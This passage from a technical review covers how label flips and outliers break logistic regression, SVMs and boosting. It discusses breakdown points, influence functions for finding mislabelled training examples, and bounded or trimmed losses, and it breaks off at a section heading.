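The proof relies on the clean examples, whose estimate is finite only if no straight boundary separates the two classes. Whatever the proportions of the coefficients, at least one clean example is then on the wrong side, and its loss grows without limit as the coefficients are scaled up. Setting every coefficient to zero gives a total loss of $(n+m)\log 2$, wherever the added points are. Once the coefficients are large enough, the misclassified clean example alone has a greater loss than that, so the best coefficients must be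 smaller.

The slope can vanish, however. Croux and colleagues let $p$ count all the coefficients including the intercept, so there are $p-1$ input variables, and they show that $2(p-1)$ added points can bring the slope as close to zero as the adversary likes. The addition breakdown point is therefore at most

$$\frac{2(p-1)}{n+2(p-1)},$$

which tends to zero as the dataset grows. The adversary goes far out along each input axis and places two points there, with the same input and opposite labels. A boundary that stays well away from one of these pairs gets one of its two points badly wrong. A boundary that passes close to all the pairs lies far from the clean data, so all the clean examples fall on one side of it and one whole class is badly wrong. Either mistake costs more than setting all the coefficients to zero, unless the slope is tiny.

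Croux and colleagues illustrate this with 39 observations from a physiology experiment, which recorded whether blood vessels in the fingers constricted after a person breathed in. The inputs are the logarithms of the volume of air and the rate of breathing in. With two input variables, the theorem requires four added points, or 4 out of 43, but here one was enough. They added a positive example at $(s,s)$ and moved $s$ towards minus infinity. The two slope coefficients, originally 5.220 and 4.631, shrank towards zero, and the share of observations classified correctly fell to nearly 50%. Moving the same point far in the other direction, where the model predicts a positive label, barely affected the fit.

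Once the slope has vanished, the fitted probability for every input equals the share of positive labels, so the classifier puts everything in the larger class. Croux and colleagues warn that a vanishing slope is harder to notice than an exploding one, because the standard errors become very large only when the estimate explodes. Dong and Guo (2020), in *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression*, show that penalising large coefficients always keeps the estimate bounded, but that replacing about twice as many observations as there are input variables can still shrink the slope to zero.

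A small slope is harmless if the intercept shrinks in proportion, because the boundary then stays where it was. It is harmful when the slope shrinks faster than the intercept and the boundary moves beyond the data.

As a remedy, Croux and colleagues give zero weight to examples whose inputs lie far from the rest. In their simulations, adding 11 outliers to each sample of 100 observations lowered ordinary logistic regression's accuracy on the original observations from 63.8% to 59.4%, while the weighted version stayed at about 63.4%. But the weights depend only on the inputs, so flipping labels doesn't change them, and the method does nothing against an adversary who changes only labels.

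### When better labels make the estimate diverge

Replacing observations, unlike adding them, can send the estimate to infinity. Andreas Christmann showed in 1994 that the number of replacements needed is the same for every sensible estimator and equals the overlap of the dataset. *Measuring overlap in logistic regression* (Christmann and Rousseeuw, 1999) defines the overlap as the smallest number of observations whose removal lets a straight boundary separate the classes, where points of either class may lie on the boundary. If there is no overlap, making the coefficients larger can always improve the fit, so no finite estimate exists.

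The overlap is often small. Christmann and Rousseeuw found an overlap of 3 for the 39 breathing observations and 5 for a dataset of 189 births with ten input variables. Genuine data can also be separable by chance, so no estimator for this model can always have a high replacement breakdown point.

Label flips have the same effect as replacements here. Each observation that prevents the classes from being separated is on the wrong side of some boundary, and flipping its label puts it on the right side. Christmann and Rousseeuw give a ten-point example in which one positive point sits among the negatives. The estimate is finite with that label, but if the label changes to negative, a line separates the classes and the estimate diverges.

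That change may well be a correction. If the odd label was wrong, a relabelling rule that repairs it causes a "breakdown" by the usual definition, even though it improves the boundary. Removing observations has the same problem. Christmann and Rousseeuw note that robust methods that discard outliers can leave data without overlap between the classes. In the breathing experiment, two of the three observations that prevent separation are well-known outliers that such methods tend to down-weight.

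A few wrong labels can even improve the fit. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, study random flips at a rate $\rho$ below one half. Flipping a label with probability $\rho$ is equivalent to replacing it by a coin toss with probability $2\rho$, since half the coin tosses leave the label as it was. On average over the flips, the training loss of a classifier $f$ is therefore

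$$(1-2\rho)\left[\hat L(f)+\frac{2\rho}{1-2\rho}\,\hat R(f)\right],$$

where $\hat L$ is the loss on the clean labels and $\hat R$ is the expected loss on coin-toss labels. Large coefficients are confidently wrong about half the coin tosses, so $\hat R$ grows with the size of the coefficients and works as a penalty on them. At a flip rate of 10%, the penalty has weight 0.25.

For linear classifiers with $d$ input variables, Lee and Barber bound the excess loss by a constant times

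$$\sqrt{\rho}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}} .$$

The first term is the bias the flips introduce, and the second is the instability they reduce. The sum is smallest when $\rho$ is about $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$, which shrinks as the dataset grows. In a simulation with 50 input variables, a small flip rate substantially lowered the logistic loss on test data with 400 training examples, but did not visibly lower it with 2,000. Logistic loss penalizes overconfidence, and Lee and Barber leave open whether the flips also reduce the number of misclassified examples. An ordinary penalty would prevent the divergence without any wrong labels.

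### The angular breakdown point

Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, replace the size of the slope with its direction. Let $\beta_0$ be the best slope for the underlying distribution and $\hat\beta(\tilde Z)$ the slope fitted after the adversary has replaced $m$ of the $n$ examples. The angular breakdown point is

$$\min\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \hat\beta(\tilde Z)^{\top}\beta_0\le 0 \text{ for some choice of the } m \text{ replacements}\right\}.$$

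The condition means that the fitted slope is zero or at least 90 degrees from $\beta_0$. Since $\beta_0$ is unknown in practice, a second version measures the angle from the slope fitted to the clean sample.

Zhao and colleagues give a toy example with two classes of 100 normally distributed points each, centred at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The best possible error is about 16%. When they replaced one positive point with a positive outlier near $(-240,0)$, the error rose to 45% for logistic regression and for AdaBoost, a boosting method, and to 44.5% for an SVM. All three boundaries turned nearly perpendicular to the correct one, but the coefficients stayed bounded, so this failure would not count as breakdown under the usual definition.

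Their first theorem shows that this happens for any loss that decreases towards zero for confidently correct scores and grows without limit for confidently wrong ones. The three methods above all use such losses. The adversary places a positive example at $-c\beta_0$ and lets $c$ grow. For any slope within 90 degrees of $\beta_0$, the example's score becomes hugely negative and its loss grows without limit, so training must produce a slope outside that range. The angular breakdown point is therefore $1/n$, as it is for squared loss.

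The second theorem covers bounded losses, which have a maximum value $C$. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{u})$ for a score $u$ in favour of the observed label, has $C=1$. Here $m$ corrupted examples can add at most $mC/n$ to the average loss. The classifier withstands every choice of $m$ outliers exactly when the best slope within 90 degrees of $\beta_0$ beats the best slope outside that range on the remaining clean data, even if every outlier costs the first slope $C$ and the second nothing. (If the second has all its coefficients at zero, each outlier costs it the loss at a score of zero.) Let $\Delta$ be the gap in training loss between the best slopes inside and outside the range before any corruption. Then it takes at least

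$$\frac{n\Delta}{4C}$$

outliers to cause an angular breakdown. With 200 examples, a sigmoid loss and a gap of 0.2, that is ten outliers.

This bound depends on finding the global minimum. Bounded losses are not convex, so training may stop at a worse local minimum. Zhao and colleagues say the breakdown point of such minima is unclear. Choosing a loss with a smaller maximum may not help, because the gap may shrink too.

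### Flips that leave the inputs in place

The bounded-loss guarantee also holds for label flips, since a flip is one kind of replacement. The result that one point suffices to cause breakdown does not carry over, because it requires moving an input arbitrarily far away, and an adversary who only flips labels cannot move inputs. For logistic loss, flipping the label of an example with score $s$ changes its loss by $|s|$, which is bounded if the inputs and coefficients are bounded.

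Another theorem by Zhao and colleagues, on kernel methods, makes this precise. Kernel methods compare inputs through a similarity function, and the theorem shows that either a bounded loss or a bounded similarity is enough for robustness. The ordinary linear classifier is the special case in which the similarity is an inner product, and this is bounded if no input is longer than some $R$. Suppose the training objective includes a penalty $\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ and the intercept never exceeds $M$ in size. The slope can then be no longer than $\sqrt{\ell(0)/\lambda}$, where $\ell$ is the loss, and no example can cost more than

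$$\ell\!\left(-M-R\sqrt{\ell(0)/\lambda}\right).$$

This number takes the place of $C$ in the bound. For logistic regression with $R=2$, $M=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, it is about 6.3. With a dataset of 1,000 and a gap of 0.2, an adversary would have to replace at least eight examples. For a fixed gap, the required number grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

An example with a single input shows how different the two kinds of attack are. In a set of 100 messages, the first contains 1 link, the second 2, and so on up to 100, and the 20 messages with more than 80 links are spam. The classes are separable, so the filter uses logistic regression with a small penalty on the slope. With one input, the slope has the same sign as the average number of links in messages labelled spam minus the average in those labelled legitimate. These averages are 90.5 and 40.5.

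An adversary who can change inputs replaces the one-link message with a legitimate message containing 4,001 links. The legitimate average then equals the spam average of 90.5, so the slope is zero; with more links it would be negative. An adversary who can only flip labels does best by flipping the nine spam messages with the most links and the nine legitimate messages with the fewest. The spam average is then 49.6 and the legitimate average is 50.7, so the slope has reversed. No set of 17 flips can reverse it. The angular breakdown point is therefore 1% when the adversary can change inputs and 18% when it can only flip labels.

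Other datasets are much more fragile, even with their inputs fixed. On the one described earlier from Long and Servedio's *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2010), random flips make convex-loss methods no better than guessing. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute this failure to the restriction to linear boundaries rather than to the convex loss. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (2020) identifies conditions on the data under which minimising a standard convex loss still yields a good linear classifier after an adversary flips some of the labels. So a convex loss alone does not determine what fraction of flips a linear classifier can withstand.

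Zhao and colleagues also tested random label flips alone. They trained linear classifiers to tell malignant from benign breast tumours on 100 examples, 50 from each class, and flipped up to 50 labels. At 50 flips, the slope had turned by at least 90 degrees in 61% of 100 runs for logistic regression and AdaBoost, in 48% for the SVM and in only 8% for the sigmoid loss.

The 8% cannot come from the training labels alone. When exactly half the labels are flipped at random, each resulting dataset is as likely as the same dataset with every label reversed. A learner that treats the classes alike fits opposite slopes to these two datasets, so its slope should be at least 90 degrees off in at least half the runs on average. The separate set of 100 tuning examples, whose labels stayed correct, probably explains the difference. A bounded loss can have several local minima, and trusted labels can help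 to pick a good one. The test is therefore weak evidence of what a bounded loss can recover from flipped labels without trusted ones.

### Five definitions and 100 messages

Direction is only one possible measure of failure. A simpler learner, trained on the same 100 messages, shows how much the answer depends on the measure. It chooses a cutoff and which side to call spam, so that it disagrees with as few training labels as possible. It may put every message in one class by setting the cutoff beyond the data. Ties count against the learner.

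As with the newsletter, it takes at least $D/2$ flips for a wrong classifier that disagrees with the truth on $D$ messages to fit the labels as well as the true one. To apply each definition of breakdown, we therefore find the classifier closest to the truth that does the specified kind of damage. In the first four cases below, an adversary can place the flips so that $D/2$, rounded up, is enough. Making every prediction wrong takes one more flip than that, because after any 50 flips some other cutoff disagrees with only 49 labels.

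| Definition of breakdown | Resulting classifier | Flips needed out of 100 | Messages misclassified | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen prediction changes (the message with 80 links) | Spam from 80 links up | 1 | 1 | 0 of 20 |
| One class is lost | Everything is legitimate | 10 | 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The direction reverses | Only the one-link message is spam | 11 | 21 | 20 of 20 |
| Half of all predictions are wrong | Spam from 31 links up | 25 | 50 | 0 of 20 |
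| Every prediction is wrong | Spam up to 80 links | 51 | 100 | 20 of 20 |

Reversing the direction is hardly worse than losing a class. The filter misses all the spam in both cases, and the reversal adds only one misclassified legitimate message. When half of all predictions are wrong, the filter still catches every spam message. The direction of a slope is therefore a poor guide to the damage when the intercept can also move. The number of flips needed to reverse the direction also depends on the learner, since logistic regression needed 18 on the same data.

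"No better than chance" is ambiguous when the classes differ in size. It takes 25 flips to bring the error to 50%. But a guesser who calls a random 20% of the messages spam has an error of 32%, and 16 flips are enough to match that. If the error rates of the two classes are averaged instead, a filter that calls everything legitimate has an average error of 50%, and ten flips are enough to reach that.

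A classifier loses a class only when the number of flipped labels reaches about half the size of the smaller class. As a fraction of the training set, this is $r/2$, where the minority ratio $r$ is the smaller class's share. If 1% of a filter's training set is spam, flipping 0.5% of the labels is enough to stop it from catching spam. The overall error would rise to only 1%, so someone watching it might not notice the failure. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) also uses the class ratio in its breakdown analysis.

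Ranking may need another definition. If a company uses the scores to order messages for a human reviewer, a reversed order is worse than a random one. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (Werner, 2021) therefore defines breakdown for ranking as a sign change in every nonzero coefficient. With several input variables, this is stricter than the angular definition, because a slope can turn by 90 degrees while some coefficients keep their signs.

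One can also set a limit on acceptable error and count how many bad examples push the classifier past it. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) similarly defines a breakdown number as the fewest added points that ruin an estimator's statistical performance. An error limit avoids rewarding a useless classifier that never changes, since its error exceeds the limit before any corruption. The functional breakdown point in *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023) is also based on the behaviour of the fitted function rather than its parameters. For relabelling, an error limit seems most useful, provided that it applies to each class separately.

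The number of flips needed to change one prediction varies most. In the table's example, it is 1 for the message with 80 links but 25 for the message with 31. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows how to compute it exactly for an SVM with a small enough limit on the weight of each example. Each training example then adds a fixed amount to the score for the current prediction, and flipping its label reverses the sign of that amount. If the amounts are 5, 4, 3, 2, −1 and −1, the total is 12, and the prediction changes once the flipped amounts add up to more than 6, so flipping the two largest is enough. In general, flipping the largest amounts first until their sum exceeds half the total gives the number of flips needed.

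Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, searched real text datasets for small sets of training labels whose change would reverse a given prediction of a penalised logistic regression. For many test examples, the set they found held less than 2% of the training data. After retraining on the changed labels, the prediction flipped for 86–87% of test examples in a hate-speech dataset and 39–40% in a set of graded essays. These rates fall short of the abstract's claim that relabelling such a set can "always" flip a prediction. The search is approximate, so it may have missed smaller sets, or sets that would have flipped some of the remaining predictions.

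Yang and colleagues then flipped labels at random before looking for these sets. Up to a flip rate of 30%, the classifier's accuracy did not noticeably decline, but the average number of further label changes needed to reverse a prediction clearly fell. A company that tracked only its filter's accuracy would not notice that individual decisions were becoming easier to overturn.

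## What influence functions say about a single flipped label

Yang and colleagues used an influence function to find labels whose change would reverse a prediction. It estimates the effect of each change without retraining the classifier for every candidate set. For logistic regression, the estimated effect of a flip has a simple form. The estimate is less reliable for many flips at once, and its derivation does not hold for deep networks.

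### The slope at zero corruption

Let $F$ be the distribution of the data and $T(F)$ the estimate it produces. Move a share $\varepsilon$ of the data to a single point $z$, and write $\delta_z$ for a distribution with all its weight at $z$. The influence function, as TU Berlin's *Robust Estimation* defines it, is

$$\mathrm{IF}(z;T,F)=\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\delta_z\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

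The gross-error sensitivity is its largest size over all possible points,

$$\gamma^*=\sup_z\lVert \mathrm{IF}(z;T,F)\rVert .$$

The influence of $z$ on the mean is its distance from the mean, so $\gamma^*$ is infinite for the mean. Every point above the median of a standard normal distribution has the same influence on the median, about 1.25. Moving 1% of the data to the right therefore raises the median by about 0.0125 standard deviations, however far the data move.

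Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to machine learning. Suppose that training minimises an average loss $R(\theta)$ over the parameters $\theta$, with its minimum at $\hat\theta$. If an example $z$ with loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ receives extra weight $\varepsilon$, the new minimum satisfies

$$\nabla R(\theta)+\varepsilon\nabla \ell(z,\theta)=0 .$$

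Close to $\hat\theta$, the first term is approximately $H(\theta-\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

$$\theta-\hat\theta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$. The Hessian measures how quickly the training loss rises as the fitted parameters move in each direction, so an example has more influence in a direction where the other data barely constrain the fit.

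### One flip in logistic regression

Code the classes as 0 and 1, let $p$ be the predicted probability of class 1, and include a constant 1 in $x$ for the intercept. The gradient of the logistic loss is then $(p-y)x$. Flipping a label from 1 to 0 takes weight $1/n$ away from $(x,1)$ and gives it to $(x,0)$. The parameters therefore change by approximately

$$-\frac1n H^{-1}\big[px-(p-1)x\big]=-\frac1n H^{-1}x .$$

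The model's confidence in the example, $p$, cancels because flipping the label raises the example's loss by exactly its score, $\theta^{\top}x$, and the gradient of the score is $x$ for every $p$.

Removing the same example changes the parameters by only $1-p$ times as much as flipping its label, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. When $p$ is 99%, flipping the label has 100 times the estimated effect of removing the example. This helps explain a comparison by Yang and colleagues. On hate-speech data without added label errors, they estimated that reversing a prediction took 49 label changes on average, compared with 412 removals using the better of two removal methods. The averages were 139 and 637 for film reviews, and 67 and 440 for loan applications.

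Confidence still matters through the Hessian, which for logistic regression is

$$H=\frac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^{\top}.$$

When the model is confident about most of the training set, the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ are small, so $H$ is small and each flip has a larger estimated effect.

A small example shows how to use the formula. Suppose a company rates 200 messages for pushy wording from −2 to 2, with 40 messages at each rating. In order of rating, the numbers of spam messages are 4, 10, 20, 30 and 36. The odds of spam triple with each step, so logistic regression fits these shares exactly, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of $\log 3\approx1.10$. The matrix $nH$ has 32.2 and 43.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Flipping a spam message with rating $x$ to "legitimate" therefore changes the score of a new message with rating $t$ by about

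$$-\left(\frac{1}{32.2}+\frac{xt}{43.8}\right).$$

A new message with rating 1 has a score of 1.10. The most damaging flips are those of spam messages with rating 2, each of which lowers the score by about 0.077. Dividing 1.10 by 0.077 gives 14.3, so an estimated 15 flips will change the prediction, but refitting the model shows that it takes 21. As the flips accumulate, the predictions for pushy messages move towards 50%, so the weights $p(1-p)$ there grow and each further flip has less effect.

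The error can be much larger for a confident prediction. Suppose 1,000 issues of a newsletter are identical and one input only identifies the newsletter. Without a penalty on the coefficients, the fitted probability of spam is the share of issues labelled spam. If 990 are labelled spam, the score is 4.6 and the first flip lowers it by about 0.10. The formula predicts that 46 flips will change the classification, but it changes only when fewer than half the issues are labelled spam, which takes 491 flips.

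Yang and colleagues found the same kind of error when they retrained their models. Of the label sets they had calculated would reverse a prediction, 51% to 87% did so, depending on the dataset and text features.

### Inputs far from the rest

The influence of a flip grows with the size of the input. If a data-entry error gives one spam message in the rated dataset a rating of 10, its predicted probability of spam is almost exactly 1. Removing the message would change almost nothing, but flipping its label would lower the score of the rating-1 message by about 0.26, as much as three or four of the best ordinary flips combined.

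Victoria-Feser (2000), in *Robust Logistic Regression for Binomial Responses*, makes the same distinction. For ordinary logistic regression, the influence function is bounded in the label but unbounded in the input. She warns that even a bounded effect can be large enough to bias the estimate. She tests this by flipping random labels in simulated datasets with two normally distributed inputs.

In some settings, flipping one label in 100 visibly biased the ordinary estimate, while three robust alternatives, which give less weight to badly fitted examples, generally withstood up to 4% of labels being flipped. In another setting, with different true coefficients and 100 examples, all four methods were almost unbiased with up to 5% flipped. Victoria-Feser calls the smallest share of errors that visibly biases a robust method its breakdown point, and the lowest she found for label errors alone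 was 3%. At 3%, the estimates were biased but not useless, so this is not a breakdown point in the usual sense. She also flipped labels at random instead of searching for the most harmful flips.

### From the slope to the breakdown point

For each share $\varepsilon$ of bad data, the bias curve gives the largest change in the estimate that an adversary can cause. In standard cases, the gross-error sensitivity is the slope of this curve at $\varepsilon=0$, and the breakdown point is where the curve becomes vertical.

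We can calculate the whole curve for the median of normally distributed data. Bad data move the median the most when they all lie far to one side, say above the good data. The median then moves to the point with a share $0.5/(1-\varepsilon)$ of the good data below it.

| Share of bad data | Change predicted from the slope | Largest actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.43 |
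| 40% | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 49% | 0.61 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 0.63 | unlimited |

Hampel's rule of thumb implies that the prediction should be very accurate in the first row, which is at a quarter of the breakdown point, and still quite usable somewhat beyond the second row. The prediction is 13% too low in the first row and 27% too low in the second. Close to the breakdown point, the slope at zero is useless for prediction.

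An estimator can have a bounded influence function and still have a very low breakdown point. For normally distributed data, a trimmed mean that discards the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of the data has a gross-error sensitivity of about 2.4, less than twice the median's, but its breakdown point is 1%, compared with the median's 50%. The same problem arises in higher dimensions. Hampel cites a 1976 result by Maronna that the breakdown point of a broad class of estimators, many of them with bounded influence, is at most one divided by the number of dimensions.

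Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, gave conditions for classifiers that minimise a convex loss to have an influence function, and for that function to be bounded. Their special cases include support vector machines, least squares, the AdaBoost loss and kernel logistic regression. They also obtained some results on the bias curve, which they call the maxbias.

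For label flips in penalised logistic regression, one can bound the change directly, without extrapolating from a slope. Suppose the training objective includes a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on all the coefficients, including the intercept, and no input is longer than $R$. Each flip adds a linear term, $\pm\theta^{\top}x/n$, to the objective. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards by at least $2\lambda$ in every direction, so $m$ flips can move the coefficients by at most

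$$\frac{mR}{2\lambda n}.$$

This holds for any number of flips. With $n=1{,}000$, $R=2$ and $\lambda=0.1$, each flip moves the coefficients by at most 0.01 and any score by at most 0.02. Flipping any 49 labels therefore can't change the predicted label of a point with a score of 1.

Even if an adversary flips every label, the coefficients move by at most $R/(2\lambda)$, which is 10 in this example. The bias curve never becomes vertical, so the method never breaks down by the usual definition, even though flipping every label reverses every coefficient and therefore every prediction. A bound on a classifier's coefficients is useful only when it is small compared with the scores.

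### Using influence to find wrong labels

Koh and Liang also proposed influence scores as a way to find mislabelled examples. Their score, often called self-influence, estimates how much an example's own loss would rise if it were removed from the training set. For logistic regression it is

$$\frac1n(p-y)^2\,x^{\top}H^{-1}x .$$

The first factor is large when the model gives the label a low probability, and the second is large when the input lies in a direction that few other examples constrain. Ranking examples by training loss uses only the label's probability.

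Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on 4,147 emails from the Enron spam dataset after flipping a random 10% of the labels. They simulated a reviewer who inspected the training examples in order of self-influence and corrected any flipped label. This order repaired the dataset with fewer inspections than checking the examples with the highest loss first or checking at random. The result held over 40 repetitions with different flips.

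The reviewer in this test always knew the correct label, so a false alarm wasted time but introduced no errors. A rule that changes every suspicious label without review can make correct labels wrong. In the example of 200 rated messages, the four legitimate messages with rating 2 and the four spam messages with rating −2 have the highest self-influence scores, about 0.10 each, compared with 0.03 for the next highest. All eight labels may be correct, because pushy wording predicts spam only imperfectly. If they are, a rule that relabelled the top eight would introduce eight errors into a clean dataset.

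Yang and colleagues found this problem in practice. They flipped 30% of the training labels, then took test examples that the classifier got wrong and searched for the label changes that would reverse each prediction. On the hate-speech data, the average set of changes contained 56 flipped labels and eight correct ones. On the loan data, it contained about 12 flipped labels and 23 correct ones. Changing the labels in such a loan set might fix the prediction, but about two thirds of the changes would be wrong.

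### Flips that hide one another

Self-influence works best when the wrong labels do not support each other. *Integrated Influence* (2025), which tests several attribution methods on mislabelled images, explains that randomly chosen mislabelled examples differ in how their inputs relate to their labels, so each one should contribute most to its own training error. This reasoning fails if an adversary chooses flips that agree with one another.

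Suppose the company adds 20 identical issues of a newsletter, all really spam, to the rated dataset, along with an input that identifies the newsletter. If one issue has a flipped label, its self-influence is 0.95, far above that of any other example. If nine issues have flipped labels, the fitted probability of spam is 55%, and the self-influence of each flipped issue is only 0.06. The eight surprising but possibly correct labels among the rated messages now rank higher than the flipped issues. A majority vote among the issues would still repair all nine flips.

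With 11 flips, the fitted probability of spam falls to 45%. The flipped issues now have a self-influence of 0.04, and the nine correctly labelled ones have 0.06. Within the newsletter, a rule that relabels the highest scores first would therefore start with the correct labels. Statisticians call this masking, because bad examples hide one another by changing the fit used to judge them.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well influence estimates work for groups. For a test prediction, a group's estimated influence is the sum of its members' estimated influences. Koh and colleagues point out that removing one member of a cluster may barely change a model even though removing the whole cluster would change it a lot.

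Koh and colleagues trained penalised logistic regression on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups consisted of examples that shared a feature or formed a cluster, some were random, and some consisted of examples with large estimated influence on a test example. They then compared each group's estimated influence with the effect of removing the group and retraining.

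The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, so the estimates reliably showed which groups mattered most. But the errors were often large, and the estimates usually understated the effect. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples in which the correlation is not high and the effect is not understated. The high correlations therefore depend on properties of the datasets they tested, which an adversary need not preserve.

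These tests concerned removals, and flips behave differently. Removing a group also removes its contribution to the Hessian, so the fit changes more than the influence formula predicts. Koh and colleagues found that recalculating the Hessian without the group and taking one Newton step, the standard correction based on second derivatives, gave much more accurate estimates. For label flips in logistic regression, the Newton step equals the influence estimate, because the inputs stay in place and the Hessian at the original fit does not depend on the labels. The rated messages and the newsletter show that the formula can also overstate the effect of many flips. Refitting the model after each batch of flips would avoid this error but take more computation.

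### Why deep networks break the derivation

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that this minimum is unique, and that the Hessian there is invertible. Deep networks generally violate all three.

Even a very small model can have a Hessian with no inverse. Suppose a classifier computes its score as $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are trained weights. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the best weights form a curve instead of a single point. The loss is constant along that curve, so the Hessian has no curvature in that direction and cannot be inverted. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) treats non-invertible Hessians as a known property of neural networks. Training also often stops before it reaches any minimum.

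The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number to the curvature in every direction so that an inverse exists. In a direction with no curvature, a damping term of 0.01 multiplies the gradient by 100, and a term of 0.001 multiplies it by 1,000. The estimated change in the weights can therefore depend heavily on a number the analyst chose.

Koh and Liang used a damping term of 0.01 on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. The network had 2,616 parameters and had not converged after 500,000 training steps. For the 100 training examples with the most influence on one test digit, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual changes by removing each example and continuing training from the existing weights. Training again from random weights would have been a harder test, since the network could have reached a different minimum.

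In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence function estimates can become inaccurate as networks grow. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) argues that the estimates match the effect of retraining from scratch poorly, and are much closer to what happens when a network adjusts to the new data while staying close to its existing weights and predictions. The poor match with retraining is a serious limitation for a defender who wants to know what a network would have learned without a flipped label.

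A method that estimates the effects of retraining poorly can still rank suspicious labels well, and recent tests measure this ranking. *Integrated Influence* uses 1,000 training images with 10% of the labels flipped at random. It tests a four-layer network on handwritten digits and a larger network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also mislabels 10% of the training data and ranks 5,000 examples by self-influence, using a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Its measure is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correct one, which doesn't show how many labels a defender should change.

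In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) took 11,791 images of fours and nines and relabelled a random 20% of the nines as fours. They trained a network with three convolutional layers, then scored each training image by its average influence on the loss of the test images that the network misclassified. To make the calculation feasible, they kept only the diagonal of the Hessian. Using one threshold, they caught almost 90% of the flipped labels and flagged only 0.40% of the correct ones.

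This would be a very good result for a relabelling rule. About 1,190 labels were wrong, and changing every flagged label would leave about 160 wrong, including about 40 new errors. But the method needs trusted labels for test images to identify which are misclassified, and a defender would have to choose the threshold without knowing which training labels were flipped.

The same approach worked much less well on chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues flipped 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and trained a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters. They calculated the Hessian for the last layer only. Flipped labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels also had high scores. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training examples had flipped labels. Jørgensen and colleagues call this significant because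 only 20% of the training labels were flipped, but at that rate chance alone would produce at least three in ten about a third of the time. The true rate was lower because they flipped only positive labels, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but one X-ray is little evidence. They suggest that the last-layer approximation and the difficulty of the images may explain the weaker result.

Memorization can also make a flipped label hard to detect. If a network gives a flipped label a probability of 99.9%, its prediction differs from that label by only 0.001. The example's gradient is then tiny, and with a fixed damping term so is its self-influence, just as for a correctly labelled example that the network fits equally well. Stopping training early can keep wrong labels detectable, but it also leaves the parameters further from the minimum that the derivation assumes.

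## Training rules with a proved breakdown point

A defender can change the training rule so that examples which badly contradict the fit stop affecting it, instead of looking for wrong labels after training. The rule can use a bounded loss, or a trimmed loss, which ignores a fixed number of the examples with the largest losses. For some linear and kernel classifiers, there are proofs of how many flipped labels such a rule withstands.

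### How bounded and trimmed losses work

Let $u$ be the score in favour of the observed label, so that at $u=-5$ the classifier confidently predicts the other label. The size of the loss's slope at $u$ determines how strongly the example influences the fit. At $u=-5$ it is about 148 for AdaBoost's exponential loss, 0.99 for logistic loss and 0.007 for the sigmoid loss. Li and Bradic (2015), in *Boosting in the presence of outliers*, attribute AdaBoost's fragility to its unbounded weights, because boosting keeps refitting the examples it gets most wrong. They replace the exponential loss with non-convex losses whose slope shrinks for such examples.

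The sigmoid loss also has an exact property under random flips. Its values at $u$ and $-u$ add up to 1, so if each label flips with probability $\sigma$, the average loss on an example is

$$(1-\sigma)\,\ell(u)+\sigma\,\ell(-u)=(1-2\sigma)\,\ell(u)+\sigma .$$

The flips shrink the clean loss and add a constant, so with unlimited data the same classifier is best at every flip rate below one half. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) gives similar results for other bounded losses, including the ramp loss, and shows that the standard SVM lacks this tolerance.

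The standard SVM uses the hinge loss, $h(u)=\max(0,1-u)$, which grows without limit as $u$ falls. The ramp loss caps the hinge loss at 1, which amounts to letting the learner leave out any example for a penalty of 1. Trimming fixes the number of examples to leave out instead of the penalty.

Relabelling during training works in much the same way. *A Mathematical Programming approach to Binary Supervised Classification with Label Noise* (Blanco, Japón and Puerto, 2020) builds the choice of which labels to change into the SVM's optimisation problem. In a simple version of this idea, changing a label adds a penalty $c$, so an example contributes the smaller of $h(u)$ and $c+h(-u)$. For $c\le 2$ and $u<-1$, the contribution is $c$ however wrong the label looks, so this kind of relabelling is training with a bounded loss.

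All these methods can fail if the classifier starts out badly wrong, because the examples it ignores may be the correctly labelled ones that could have corrected it.

### The robust (ν, μ)-SVM

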